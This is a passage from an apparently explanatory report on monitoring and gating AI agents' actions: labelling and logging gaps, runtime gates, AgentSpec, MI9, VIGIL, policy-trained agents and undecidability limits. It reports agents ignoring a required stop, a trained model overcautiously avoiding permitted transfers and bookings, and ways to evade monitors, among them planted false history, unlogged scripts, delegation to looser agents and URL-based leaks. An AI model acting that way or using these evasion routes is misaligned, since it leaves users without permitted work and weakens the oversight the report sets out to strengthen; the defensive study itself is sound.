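| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% |

The consent figures are close to what the formula predicts. A marketing email usually carries one category of personal data, the email address. If that label is missing, the event seems to contain no personal data, so the consent rule does not apply. C-Trace should therefore miss about as many consent violations as there are missing labels.

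Minimisation violations often involve two unnecessary items, such as a date of birth and an identity number, and either one triggers the rule. If labels disappear independently, both are missing in 1% of cases when 10% of labels are lost, and in 25% of cases when half are lost. The measured figures are somewhat higher but show the same pattern.

The purpose rule missed nothing because the researchers did not delete any purpose labels, but those labels can also be wrong. If an operator mistakenly labelled the marketing tool's purpose as "support", which does not require consent, C-Trace would allow every marketing email, even to customers who had not agreed to it.

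Extra category labels, by contrast, cause false alarms. Adding wrong ones at a 10% rate led C-Trace to flag up to 16% of harmless conversations. At a 50% rate, it flagged 54% of the harmless conversations for Shopper.

Random deletion probably makes labelling errors look less harmful than they are, because real errors tend to be systematic. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand, and their keyword patterns matched the hand labels exactly for 47 of them. The errors on the other seven were systematic. If C-Trace's patterns missed every address written in one country's format, customers there would have little protection, and an attacker who found the gap could exploit it repeatedly.

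Small changes in labelling can also shift a monitor's overall results. Kekatos and colleagues applied the same rules to the same AgentDojo runs with four different ways of labelling tools. Depending on the labelling, the monitor detected 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and raised an alarm on 26.0% to 43.9% of ordinary runs.

C-Trace used simple text patterns to find personal data. A current language model would probably miss less, but a call to one usually takes at least tens of thousands of times longer than checking the rules, which takes about two millionths of a second per event. Kahani and colleagues recommend using a labelling method that misses as little as possible and blocking the action when a label is uncertain.

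### What ordinary logs leave out

C-Trace creates its own record, but many companies will want to check rules using logs they already keep. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes widely used formats for such logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes the basic unit, a span, as one timed step of a trace, such as a call to a model or a tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a span should contain. By default, a span leaves out the agent's instructions and the model's inputs and outputs. Tool arguments and results are also optional, and the document marks them as potentially sensitive. A default log can therefore show that Shopper used its marketing tool, which may be enough to check the purpose rule. The minimisation and erasure rules can't be checked, because the log doesn't show what data Shopper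 passed to the tool or what it told the customer. Like "approve, send", the office agent's log would not show which file was sent.

The document's standard operations include model calls, tool calls and document searches, but not approvals or consents. Operators can record these separately, but each may do so differently. The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released a version there by 21 August.

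Approvals may also appear only in free text. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get approval before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user explicitly approved the change beforehand. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so none of these approvals would appear in a log of tool calls.

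In AgentDojo, the problem is the format of the benchmark. Each run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve what the agent proposes, and even better logs would contain no such approval.

Rules about elapsed time need still more information. AgentDojo and two other public collections that Kekatos and colleagues studied record the order of events but not their times. With such a record, nobody can check whether a customer's consent was less than 24 hours old when the agent exported their data. The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event:

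- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object it affected and the recipient
- the source of the information and how far to trust it
- an identifier for any approval
- the state of the system before and after

Checking the office rule requires only the action, the file, the recipient and the approval, recorded in order. Checking a rule that approvals expire after a day would also require the time.

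### Missing events and unlogged activity

A log in the right format may still be incomplete. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a logging framework and stresses that logging failures never stop the agent. This is sensible for a company that wants its service to stay available, but the agent may then keep working while events are missing from the log.

The effect depends on which event is missing from the log. A missing approval causes a false alarm, as in the AgentDojo runs. But if the log omits the email from Trace B, where the agent sent the file too early, the monitor raises no alarm. An employer who investigates only alarms will discover that the approval record is missing but not that the email record is.

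Some recording systems leave out data deliberately. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that builds compliance records on OpenTelemetry. Its settings include a sampling rate, which limits how many traces it keeps, and a maximum of ten levels of nested spans. If a company records one run in ten at random, a single violation has a 90% chance of going unrecorded. Sampling can still give a good estimate of how often violations happen, but it cannot show that none happened.

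Traccia also attaches a digital fingerprint to its evidence so that anyone can detect later changes. The fingerprint cannot show that the original log was complete, because a log that never included the office agent's early email would still have a valid fingerprint.

When several agents share a task, the relevant events may be in different logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. If one office agent obtained the approval and another sent the file, the sender's log alone would look like Trace B.

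Agents can also act outside the channels the logging software covers. OpenTelemetry advises developers to add records by hand for any tool calls that its automatic logging misses. AgentTrace can record requests made through common web and database software, which would reveal some of what an agent's scripts do. But if the office agent writes a script that sends a file by some other route, the log may record only that the agent ran a script.

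Missing tool calls also make it harder to reconstruct what happened. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) built a program that works out from a trace what an agent did and what evidence it had. For two agents whose traces included tool calls, the program's reports captured on average 90% and 84% of the items in human annotators' reconstructions. The average was 64% for traces from TRAIL, a public collection that mostly shows agents' reasoning and no explicit external tool calls. The comparison covered 32 traces and the agents differed in other ways, so the missing calls may not fully explain the lower figure.

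Vineis and colleagues also separate what an agent writes from what its tools return. If the office agent writes "the manager has approved this", the log is good evidence that the agent wrote those words, but weak evidence that the manager approved anything. A reply from the approval system would be stronger evidence of the approval.

Even information that seems to come from a tool can be false. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule for a banking agent that flags transfers to anyone not in earlier account data. It raised alarms in 6 of 25 ordinary runs and caught 70% of successful attacks, while a rule that flagged every transfer raised alarms in 11 and caught 79%. But when the researchers planted false account history in the text the agent read, the monitor cleared 94% of the suspicious runs it had previously flagged.

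They fixed this by having the monitor trust only answers to lookups the agent had actually made. The planted text then had no effect, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The two versions gave identical verdicts on ordinary runs, so testing without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. The fix would not help if an attacker controlled the account database.

### The privacy cost of fuller logs

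Recording more of an agent's behaviour makes it possible to check more rules, but it also creates another store of personal data. A log complete enough to check C-Trace's erasure rule has to identify the person who asked for erasure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them. It recommends limiting who can see a log, what they may use it for and how long the company keeps it.

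More detail does not always provide the right evidence, either. The same paper notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message to be sent. Copying the whole message into the log would not add this information. An approval number and a policy reference would, and they would take up little space and reveal much less than the full message.

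Removing personal data from logs can make rules harder to check. Traccia can replace email addresses with a standard marker before the log leaves the company's system. If every address becomes the same marker, an assessor cannot tell whether the office agent sent a file to a colleague or to a stranger. The assessor could still check the office rule if each address had its own code and the log recorded whether it belonged to the company. The company would still need to protect the list that links codes to addresses.

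OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems store sensitive content separately and log only a reference to it, at least where the volume or sensitivity of the data is a concern. Engineers can then use the log without reading customers' messages, and an assessor with permission can look up the few messages that matter in a dispute.

Deleting old records also protects privacy, but it can limit later checks. Traccia deletes raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps records of human reviews and incidents. After that period, an assessor may be able to see that a reviewer approved a decision but not what the agent did. Leaving content out of the records can have a similar effect. The office employer can check its approval rule without keeping the text of any email, but if it later bans sending health information, the old logs will not show which past emails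 would have broken the new rule.

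## Checking each action before it is carried out

A complete record lets an employer discover that the office agent sent a file without approval, but by then the file has left the company. A gate can prevent the leak by checking each action before the system carries it out. A gate cannot enforce every rule this way, and computer scientists worked out much of the reason long before language-model agents existed.

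### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the second idea precise in 1985. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give equivalent definitions for sequences of actions:

- A rule φ is a safety property if every trace that violates φ has a finite opening part that nothing can rescue, so that every trace with the same opening also violates φ.
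- A rule φ is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies φ.

Huang's rule against restoring a telephone line after the contract has expired is G(restore → ¬O expired), where "expired" means that a record has shown the end of the contract. This is a safety property because once the agent restores such a line, no later event can undo the violation.

The rule that a diagnostic test must follow every repair is written G(repair → F diagnose). An agent that has made five repairs without a test can still comply by running a test now. Every finite trace therefore has a continuation that satisfies the rule, so the rule is a liveness property. Some rules combine a safety requirement with a liveness requirement, such as a rule that every repair needs the customer's consent beforehand and a test afterwards.

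### What a gate can enforce by refusing

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The mechanism sees one run at a time, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own.
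2. The mechanism does not know what the program will do next. If the trace would violate the policy by ending after the next step, the mechanism must prevent that step, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end first.
3. The mechanism must reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

Suppose a record has shown that a customer's contract has ended, and the agent proposes to restore the line. The gate blocks the action. The resulting trace contains no forbidden restoration, so it complies with the policy whether the agent continues with the task or abandons it.

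Now suppose the agent proposes a repair. If the gate allows it, the agent may finish the run without a test, and the gate will have no action left to refuse. If the gate refuses the repair, the agent complies with the rule, but the phone stays broken, even if the agent would have run the test next. The gate has then enforced a stricter rule, "no repairs". Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always secures the original one, but may also forbid acceptable runs. In the extreme case, the program may do nothing.

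The first condition also excludes standards that apply to many runs together, such as the lender's five-point limit on the gap between approval rates.

A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. The rule "a test must follow within ten minutes of every repair" is a safety property because it is violated at a definite moment. But a gate cannot enforce it by refusing actions, because time passes whether or not it refuses them. So there are some safety properties that a gate cannot enforce either.

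A rule that counts actions instead of minutes works better. If the next action after a repair must be a test, the gate can block everything else until the agent runs one. The agent could still stop working altogether, which would leave the phone untested without breaking the rule.

A gate needs little memory to enforce many safety properties. Schneider's example is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, and the gate for it has two states. It starts in "nothing read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no permitted step for sending, so the gate blocks any message. Basin and colleagues (2012) give access control based on past actions as an example of a policy that Schneider's mechanisms can enforce. The office rule is another example, because its gate only has to store which files a person has approved. Several such gates can run side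 by side and enforce all of their policies at once.

### Gates that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues examined monitors that can do more than stop a program. Their monitors can suppress an action that the program attempts, or insert one that it did not attempt. They set two requirements for such a monitor:

- Soundness means that the resulting sequence of actions always obeys the rule.
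- Transparency means that a sequence which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

A monitor that can only halt the program meets both requirements only for safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can insert and suppress actions can also enforce some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither pure safety nor pure liveness.

In Trace B from the office example, the agent tries to send the file before anyone has approved. A gate that can only refuse actions would block the email, but one that can also hold them would queue it and release it when the approval arrives, which turns Trace B into Trace A. This works if the agent can continue without the result of the held action. An agent that needs a reply from the recipient would have to wait.

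For the telephone rule, the gate could run the diagnostic itself whenever the agent tries to finish without one, because the diagnostic is a program that the gate can call. The office gate cannot supply a missing approval this way, because the approval must come from a person. Running the diagnostic also does not help if the connection fails straight after the repair.

### Scoring an action by what came before it

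The gates so far give a yes or a no. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy propose a score instead. In their framework, each policy j is a function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose value is the probability that the proposed action would violate that policy. It has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with details such as its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this run.
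- s* is the proposed next action and its input, but not its output, which does not exist yet.
- Σ is a shared state that covers all of the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened which kinds of data.

The last input, the shared state, matters for rules whose violations can't be detected from a single run. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent has read about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help, the trading agent's own path looks harmless. Only the shared state shows that the two agents are on opposite sides of this information barrier.

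Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 otherwise, and it ignores the path, the action's input and the shared state. It can therefore ban all external email, but it cannot apply that ban only after the agent has read confidential data. Instructions in a prompt are not a case of the function, because they make bad paths less likely without evaluating any action.

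For each proposed action, the gate combines the policies' scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Two of their example policies can be applied to the office agent. The first scores an external email by the most sensitive data the agent has opened, divided by the top of the scale. If the agent has opened a level 2 file on a scale that goes up to 4, the score is 0.5. The second rises with the number of steps, to discourage endless runs. After 20 steps out of a permitted 100, it gives 0.2. The combined score is

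v = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The formula multiplies the chances of compliance, which is correct only if the two violations are independent. Suppose the scores are accurate and 100 actions receive them, so that 50 violate the first policy and 20 violate the second. If the violations are independent, 10 actions violate both, so 60 violate at least one. But if all 20 are among the 50, only 50 violate at least one, and if the two groups do not overlap, 70 do. The true probability of at least one violation can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If the gate blocks actions above 0.65, it would allow this email because the formula gives 0.6, even if the true probability is 0.7.

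The scores may not be probabilities. An agent at step 20 of 100 has not broken the step limit, and being at step 20 does not make the email 20% likely to break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues call this lack of calibration the central open problem. Solving it would take many recorded runs that people have labelled as compliant or not.

The combined score also rises as an organisation adds policies. Twenty policies that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.64, so the gate may block an action that scores low under every policy. The paper advises running a new policy in a mode that only logs its results before letting it block anything.

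### A budget for violations

The framework then connects single actions to a target for the whole organisation. The organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a limit B, its risk budget. Written out, the constraint is

E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

where v_T is the combined score at the last step of a task and the sum covers all the tasks under way. With B = 0.1, the organisation could run 50 tasks at once if each has a final score of 0.002. Including useful work in the objective matters because a gate that blocks everything would meet any budget.

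Using the score of the last step can miss risk from earlier steps. Suppose the gate allows an external email with a score of 0.5, and the agent then finishes by closing the customer's ticket, which breaks no policy. If the policies score only the proposed action, as in several of the paper's examples, the final score is close to 0 and the risky email uses almost none of the budget. Adding up the risk of every allowed action would avoid this, but it could overstate the risk when several actions are part of one violation.

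*Policies on Paths* contains no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how well an organisation could keep to such a budget. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with the company Kyvvu, which is developing a product based on the framework. The product treats the scores as measures of severity. Its shared state can lag when many agents work at once, so it may miss some violations that involve two agents.

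### Three gates in tests

Published measurements of three systems show how much gates can prevent and what drawbacks they have. The systems differ mainly in how much of the run a rule can refer to.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A response can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result, or when the agent declares the task finished. A rule at that last point could run the missing diagnostic after a repair, which makes AgentSpec an editing monitor in Ligatti and colleagues' sense.

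The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports a rate of over 90%, which matches the counts if the paper excluded two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested bug, leaving 333 of 364. Acting as the user, the researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

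With a household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules came from descriptions of the same kinds of risk the tests covered, so they might not prevent a new kind of hazard.

Checking a rule took between one and three milliseconds, but asking a user takes as long as the user needs to respond. A badly written rule can prevent far more useful work than these delays do. For example, when OpenAI's o1 model wrote a rule from the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

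*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the bank Barclays. Its rules are finite-state machines, like Schneider's two-state gate but with time limits. When a rule detects a violation, the framework can respond at four levels: watch the agent more closely, stop it from making new plans, take away some of its tools, or isolate it in an environment where tools return simulated results. The response is gradual because stopping a trading agent halfway through a deal could expose the bank to a loss.

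One of MI9's example rules requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds of an agent calling the bank-transfer tool. If the system holds the transfer until the approval arrives, the rule is a precondition that a gate can enforce. If the money leaves at once, the rule applies after the action, like "run a diagnostic after every repair", and MI9 can only report that the approval is missing.

The paper also states that events arriving late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That cannot be right for this rule, because a delayed approval record would look like a missing approval.

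MI9 reports a detection rate of 99.81% and an intervention rate of 57.8% over 1,033 scenarios. These figures are weak evidence of how the state machines would perform on a working agent, because language models wrote the scenarios and the logs of what the framework did, and then calculated the metrics from those logs.

VIGIL is the system that makes most use of a run's history. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, provide six basic forms of rule, including "never", "only after" and "must later be followed by", along with general temporal formulas. A rule can also require two events to concern the same object. The office rule becomes

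prec(send with file = x, approve with file = x)

where "prec" means that the first event may happen only after the second. For each proposed action, VIGIL turns the trace and the rule into a logic problem. A solver then determines whether they are consistent and, if they are not, identifies the offending action.

VIGIL blocks an action that would break a prohibition or precondition. If a rule requires something to be done later, VIGIL judges whether it was done when the run ends, which is too late to block anything. Schneider's result would lead us to expect this difference.

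Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of agents using packaged skills, bundles of instructions and tools that come with written rules. It flagged 69 of the 72 violating runs and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Because there were only 80 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from about 4% to 19%.

One false alarm came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated the rule dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. One of the missed violations happened inside a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The trace recorded only that the agent had run the script.

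The average delay was 4.38 seconds per run. Translating the written rules took 4.05 seconds of that because it requires a call to a language model. The logical check took 0.27 seconds. A company could cut the delay by storing the translated rules and reusing them.

| | AgentSpec | MI9 | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule language | trigger, check, response | state machines with time limits | temporal rules that can link events about the same object |
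| Point of intervention | before an action, after its result, or at the end of the task | during the run, at four levels of severity | before an action; later duties at the end of the run |
| Violations | flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code; stopped all hazardous robot tasks | blocked 57.8% of attempts in synthetic logs | detected 69 of 72 in recorded runs |
| Effect on harmless work | safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | false alarms were 0.0121% of detections in synthetic logs | flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs |
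| Delay | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check, plus any wait for a person | no figure | 4.38 seconds per run, of which 0.27 for the check |

The table does not rank the systems, because each set of researchers used different tasks and counted different things. However, Li and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the same 152 runs as VIGIL, and it found 34 of the 72 violating runs and flagged 12 of the 80 harmless ones. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, where a single action is usually enough to identify a violation, VIGIL found 298 of the 300 violating runs and AgentSpec found 290. The difference between the two test sets supports the view that the history of earlier actions matters, as it did when C-Trace outperformed filters without memory.

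Part of VIGIL's lead may come from how Li and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules. They describe AgentSpec's checks as using only the pending action, but its published definition lets a check use the whole run so far. A programmer could therefore write a check that searches for an earlier approval.

Finding a violation in a recorded run is also easier than preventing one in a live run. A live agent may respond to a refusal by trying another approach, and recorded runs cannot show how often that happens. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL under conditions closer to live use, in 216 runs of skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for the outside tools. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34. In one case, the written rules required the agent to stop if a program's version was too old. The agent checked the version, did not get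 the required result, and carried on.

Agents can also escape a rule by passing work to another agent that has looser rules. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by combining the two agents' restrictions whenever one calls the other. The second agent may use only the tools that both agents are permitted to use, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. The system intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. The rules' effect on useful work is the difference between that 86.9% and the share of tasks the same agents would have completed without the rules.

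### Training the agent with the gate's verdicts

A gate does not change the agent, so the agent may keep attempting the same forbidden actions. Each refusal takes time and may disrupt the task. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) also used a gate's verdicts to train the agent.

The gate's rules came from a written policy that a program had compiled into checks. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted AgentDojo tasks in banking, travel and office work, many of them with hidden malicious instructions in the text it read. Yu then did the following:

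1. The gate replayed every run and marked each action it would have refused.
2. Runs that completed the task without a violation became good examples, and the model first trained on these alone.
3. Runs with a violation became bad examples, cut off just after the forbidden action.
4. The model trained on pairs of good and bad runs of the same task, which made it more likely to act as in the good one.

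On new tasks with the gate switched off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, averaged over three training runs. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When switched on, the gate intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%, though this result comes from a single training run.

Comparison models suggest that the gate's verdicts caused much of the improvement. After training, a model still broke a rule in 31.9% of runs when its bad examples were failed runs without violations, and in 22.0% when they were runs in which an attack had succeeded. The training also reduced violations of unfamiliar rules. After a model trained only on banking and travel, its violation rate in office work fell from 34.8% to 16.7%.

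Part of the gain, however, comes from avoiding the tools that the rules cover. The trained model made 2.2 permitted money transfers per 100 runs, down from 24.4 before training. In travel, it stopped creating calendar events, although the only two test tasks that required a change each needed one. Its success rate fell from 64.3% to zero on those two tasks and from 33.3% to 16.7% across all travel tasks. Gains in office work hid this loss in the overall average. In a separate test with an airline's rules, a model trained on such pairs changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations.

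The gate also supplied the training signal and measured the result. If its rules misstate the policy, the model learns the error and its score still improves. Of the 71 successful training runs that the gate marked as violations, 26 contained a change that the user had asked for and the gate wrongly refused. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the gate to find such refusals before they affect training.

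Training might also help with duties that a gate cannot enforce by refusing actions, such as running a test after every repair. Yu's experiment did not test this, because its rules were all prohibitions or preconditions. The trained model still attempted forbidden actions in about one run in eleven, so Yu keeps the gate in place after training.

### What companies now offer

Runtime checks have become part of commercial products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes three of Microsoft's offerings:

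- The AI Gateway in Microsoft's Foundry platform handles authentication, usage limits and policy enforcement. It can also control tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, without changes to the agent's code.
- The Agent Governance Toolkit, which is open source, provides policy enforcement and points at which software can intercept an agent's actions.
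- The Agent Control Specification defines checkpoints at an agent's inputs, model calls, tool use and outputs. High-impact actions can require a person's approval.

Other products let customers add their own gate. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a hook that runs before each tool call and can deny it. Kyvvu's engine works with agents built in LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

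Many of the gateway controls that InfoQ lists are access control in Kaptein and colleagues' sense. Authentication and restrictions on network addresses do not depend on what the agent did earlier, and a usage limit depends only on a count. A customer who wants the office rule, with a separate approval for each file, needs a gate that records each approval and the file it covers. InfoQ does not report how many violations the Microsoft products prevent or how much useful work they block.

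Companies also have to decide whether all agents stop or run unchecked when the gate is unavailable. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee. They also warn against gates that agents consult voluntarily, since an agent can skip the check. Even a compulsory gate works only if no action can bypass it, which has to be shown from the system's design.

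## Guarantees from system design, and what cannot be decided

To show that every possible run of the office agent obeys the email rule, an employer could analyse the programs that the agent runs or writes, and prove that they never send a file without approval. Or it could let the programs attempt anything, and prove that no file can leave except through the gate. A theorem from 1953 shows that the first approach cannot work for all programs, and *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) uses it to argue for the second.

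### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never emails a customer file" is one such property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "send", which a simple search can check.

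*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a script that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and tests whether each is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it performs a forbidden action, such as emailing a customer file. The script is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run of any practical length would show nothing wrong.

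Someone may settle that one script by proving the conjecture. The general argument replaces the search for primes with an arbitrary computation C, so the script becomes "run C, then email the file". This script breaks the rule if and only if C finishes. A procedure that classified every such script correctly could therefore determine, for every computation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

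Rice's original theorem covers the results that programs return, but a script can email a file without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for sequences of actions, which is what matters for agents.

Violations of a prohibition are easier to prove than compliance. If a script is forbidden to email a file but does so, running it for long enough will reveal this. But Pérez-Acle proves that no system of finite, checkable evidence can clear every safe script without also clearing an unsafe one. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no such system can identify either all the compliant programs or all the non-compliant ones.

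### Two boundaries that drift apart

McCann works at Mashin, Inc., the company behind the system that the paper's argument supports. The argument starts from two boundaries, one around everything a system can do, which depends on its tools and programming language, and one around everything its policy covers, which depends on the rules and checks people have written. Different teams usually maintain these boundaries, so they diverge over time.

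In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent leaks sensitive data by putting it into a web address and opening that address. McCann calls this route, which the filter does not cover, "risk". The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which this agent has no way to obtain, and McCann calls this pointless check "theater".

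Rice's theorem then implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its effects comply with a policy, because compliance is a property of the program's behaviour. McCann concludes that filters, monitors and training can only approximate compliance, and that adding more of them never guarantees it.

### Where the argument claims too much

The agent in McCann's example leaks data because the filter covers only one of its three tools. Anyone can see this gap from a list of the tools, and the employer can put a check on the browser too. Rice's theorem does not explain the leak, because it would matter only if the employer tried to predict from a program's code whether the program would ever leak data.

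McCann draws three consequences from the theorem. The first, that no tool can tell in general from a program's code whether it will violate a policy, is correct. The second is that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true of a monitor that has to predict the action, but a gate waits until the program proposes one and then only has to compare it with the rule. Amer and colleagues prove that a gate can block every violation and nothing else if the rule is a list of forbidden actions and the gate sees every action and can stop it.

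The third is that no content filter can determine in general whether an output violates a constraint on its meaning. An output is a finite text, and whether a perfect filter exists depends on the constraint. Amer and colleagues show that none exists for some constraints, such as "no false statements of arithmetic", if the model can produce any text of any length. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle because there are finitely many texts to classify, though nobody may know how to build it. McCann later gives a better reason why filters fail, which is that nobody can specify "harmful" exactly. This is the problem of open-textured terms, which is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

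McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it. The arithmetic is right, but an action that escapes the monitor is not necessarily a violation. McCann concludes that risk is inevitable unless someone can prove the two boundaries identical, but a small system may have a check on every tool even if nobody has written a proof.

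### What the theorem leaves possible

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that no analysis of arbitrary programs can pass only compliant programs, pass all compliant programs, and always reach a verdict. A designer can avoid this limit by giving up one of these three properties, restricting the programs, or checking something other than the program.

Checking actions is often the easiest way around undecidability. One of the paper's examples of an undecidable property is "this agent stays within its refund limit". A gate can enforce that limit by keeping a running total and refusing any refund that would take the total over the limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a similar daily cap on transfers to each recipient. Ray also points out that a gate can't reliably enforce a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because only a fallible judge can decide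 whether a text contains personal data. Checking a finished trace is no harder in principle than checking a proposed action, so a short table was enough to reach the verdict on Trace B.

Amer and colleagues identify a case in which Rice's theorem again limits what a gate can decide. Suppose the office agent emails a script to a colleague, whose computer runs it. To decide without error whether to let the email through, the gate would have to predict the script's behaviour. A second gate on the colleague's computer would avoid the problem by checking the script's actions as they happen.

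Restricting programs also works. If every program must stop within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run it for that long and observe what it does. Ethereum, a network that runs programs on many computers, limits how much each program can compute by charging for computation. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to do this is wrong. In the worst case, analysing a program is no faster than running it in a sealed test environment.

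Programs that become unsafe only after a long test are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs of 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. This is reassuring about accidents, but an attacker can make a script wait longer than the test.

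The remaining option is to refuse everything that has not been proved safe. The kernel of the Linux operating system does this with small add-on programs, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to arrive with a proof that the receiving computer can check. Both methods refuse some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows that no improvement to the rules can prevent this entirely. Crude rules can refuse many safe programs. In tests on tiny model programs, a rule that refused any program containing the forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

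### Programs that can only ask

McCann's remedy is to take away a program's ability to act and leave it only the ability to make requests. In Mashin's system there are 14 kinds of request, including calls to a language model, web requests, file operations and database queries. If the office agent ran on it, sending a file would go like this:

1. The agent's program works out what it wants to do and produces a request, such as "send Ms Lee's file to this address". Its language has no instruction for sending anything directly.
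2. A single boundary receives the request and runs four checks, including whether the program has the necessary trust level and permission.
3. If any check fails, nothing happens in the outside world and the program never gets past that request.
4. If all the checks pass, the boundary carries out the request.
5. The boundary runs three more stages, one of which records the action, and returns the result to the program.

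Rice's theorem does not apply to these checks, because the boundary examines only a short request in a fixed format and never has to analyse the program behind it, however complicated that program is. But a company cannot add this design to an existing agent as an extra layer, and McCann accepts that most current agent frameworks would need rebuilding.

### What the 454 theorems prove

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) supports the design with proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The paper reports 454 theorems with no steps left unproved, and describes about 30 of them as containing the mathematical content. The total is uncertain, though a miscount would not make any of the proofs wrong. The paper's own breakdown adds up to 548, which is also the number given by mashin-live, the account that hosts the proofs online.

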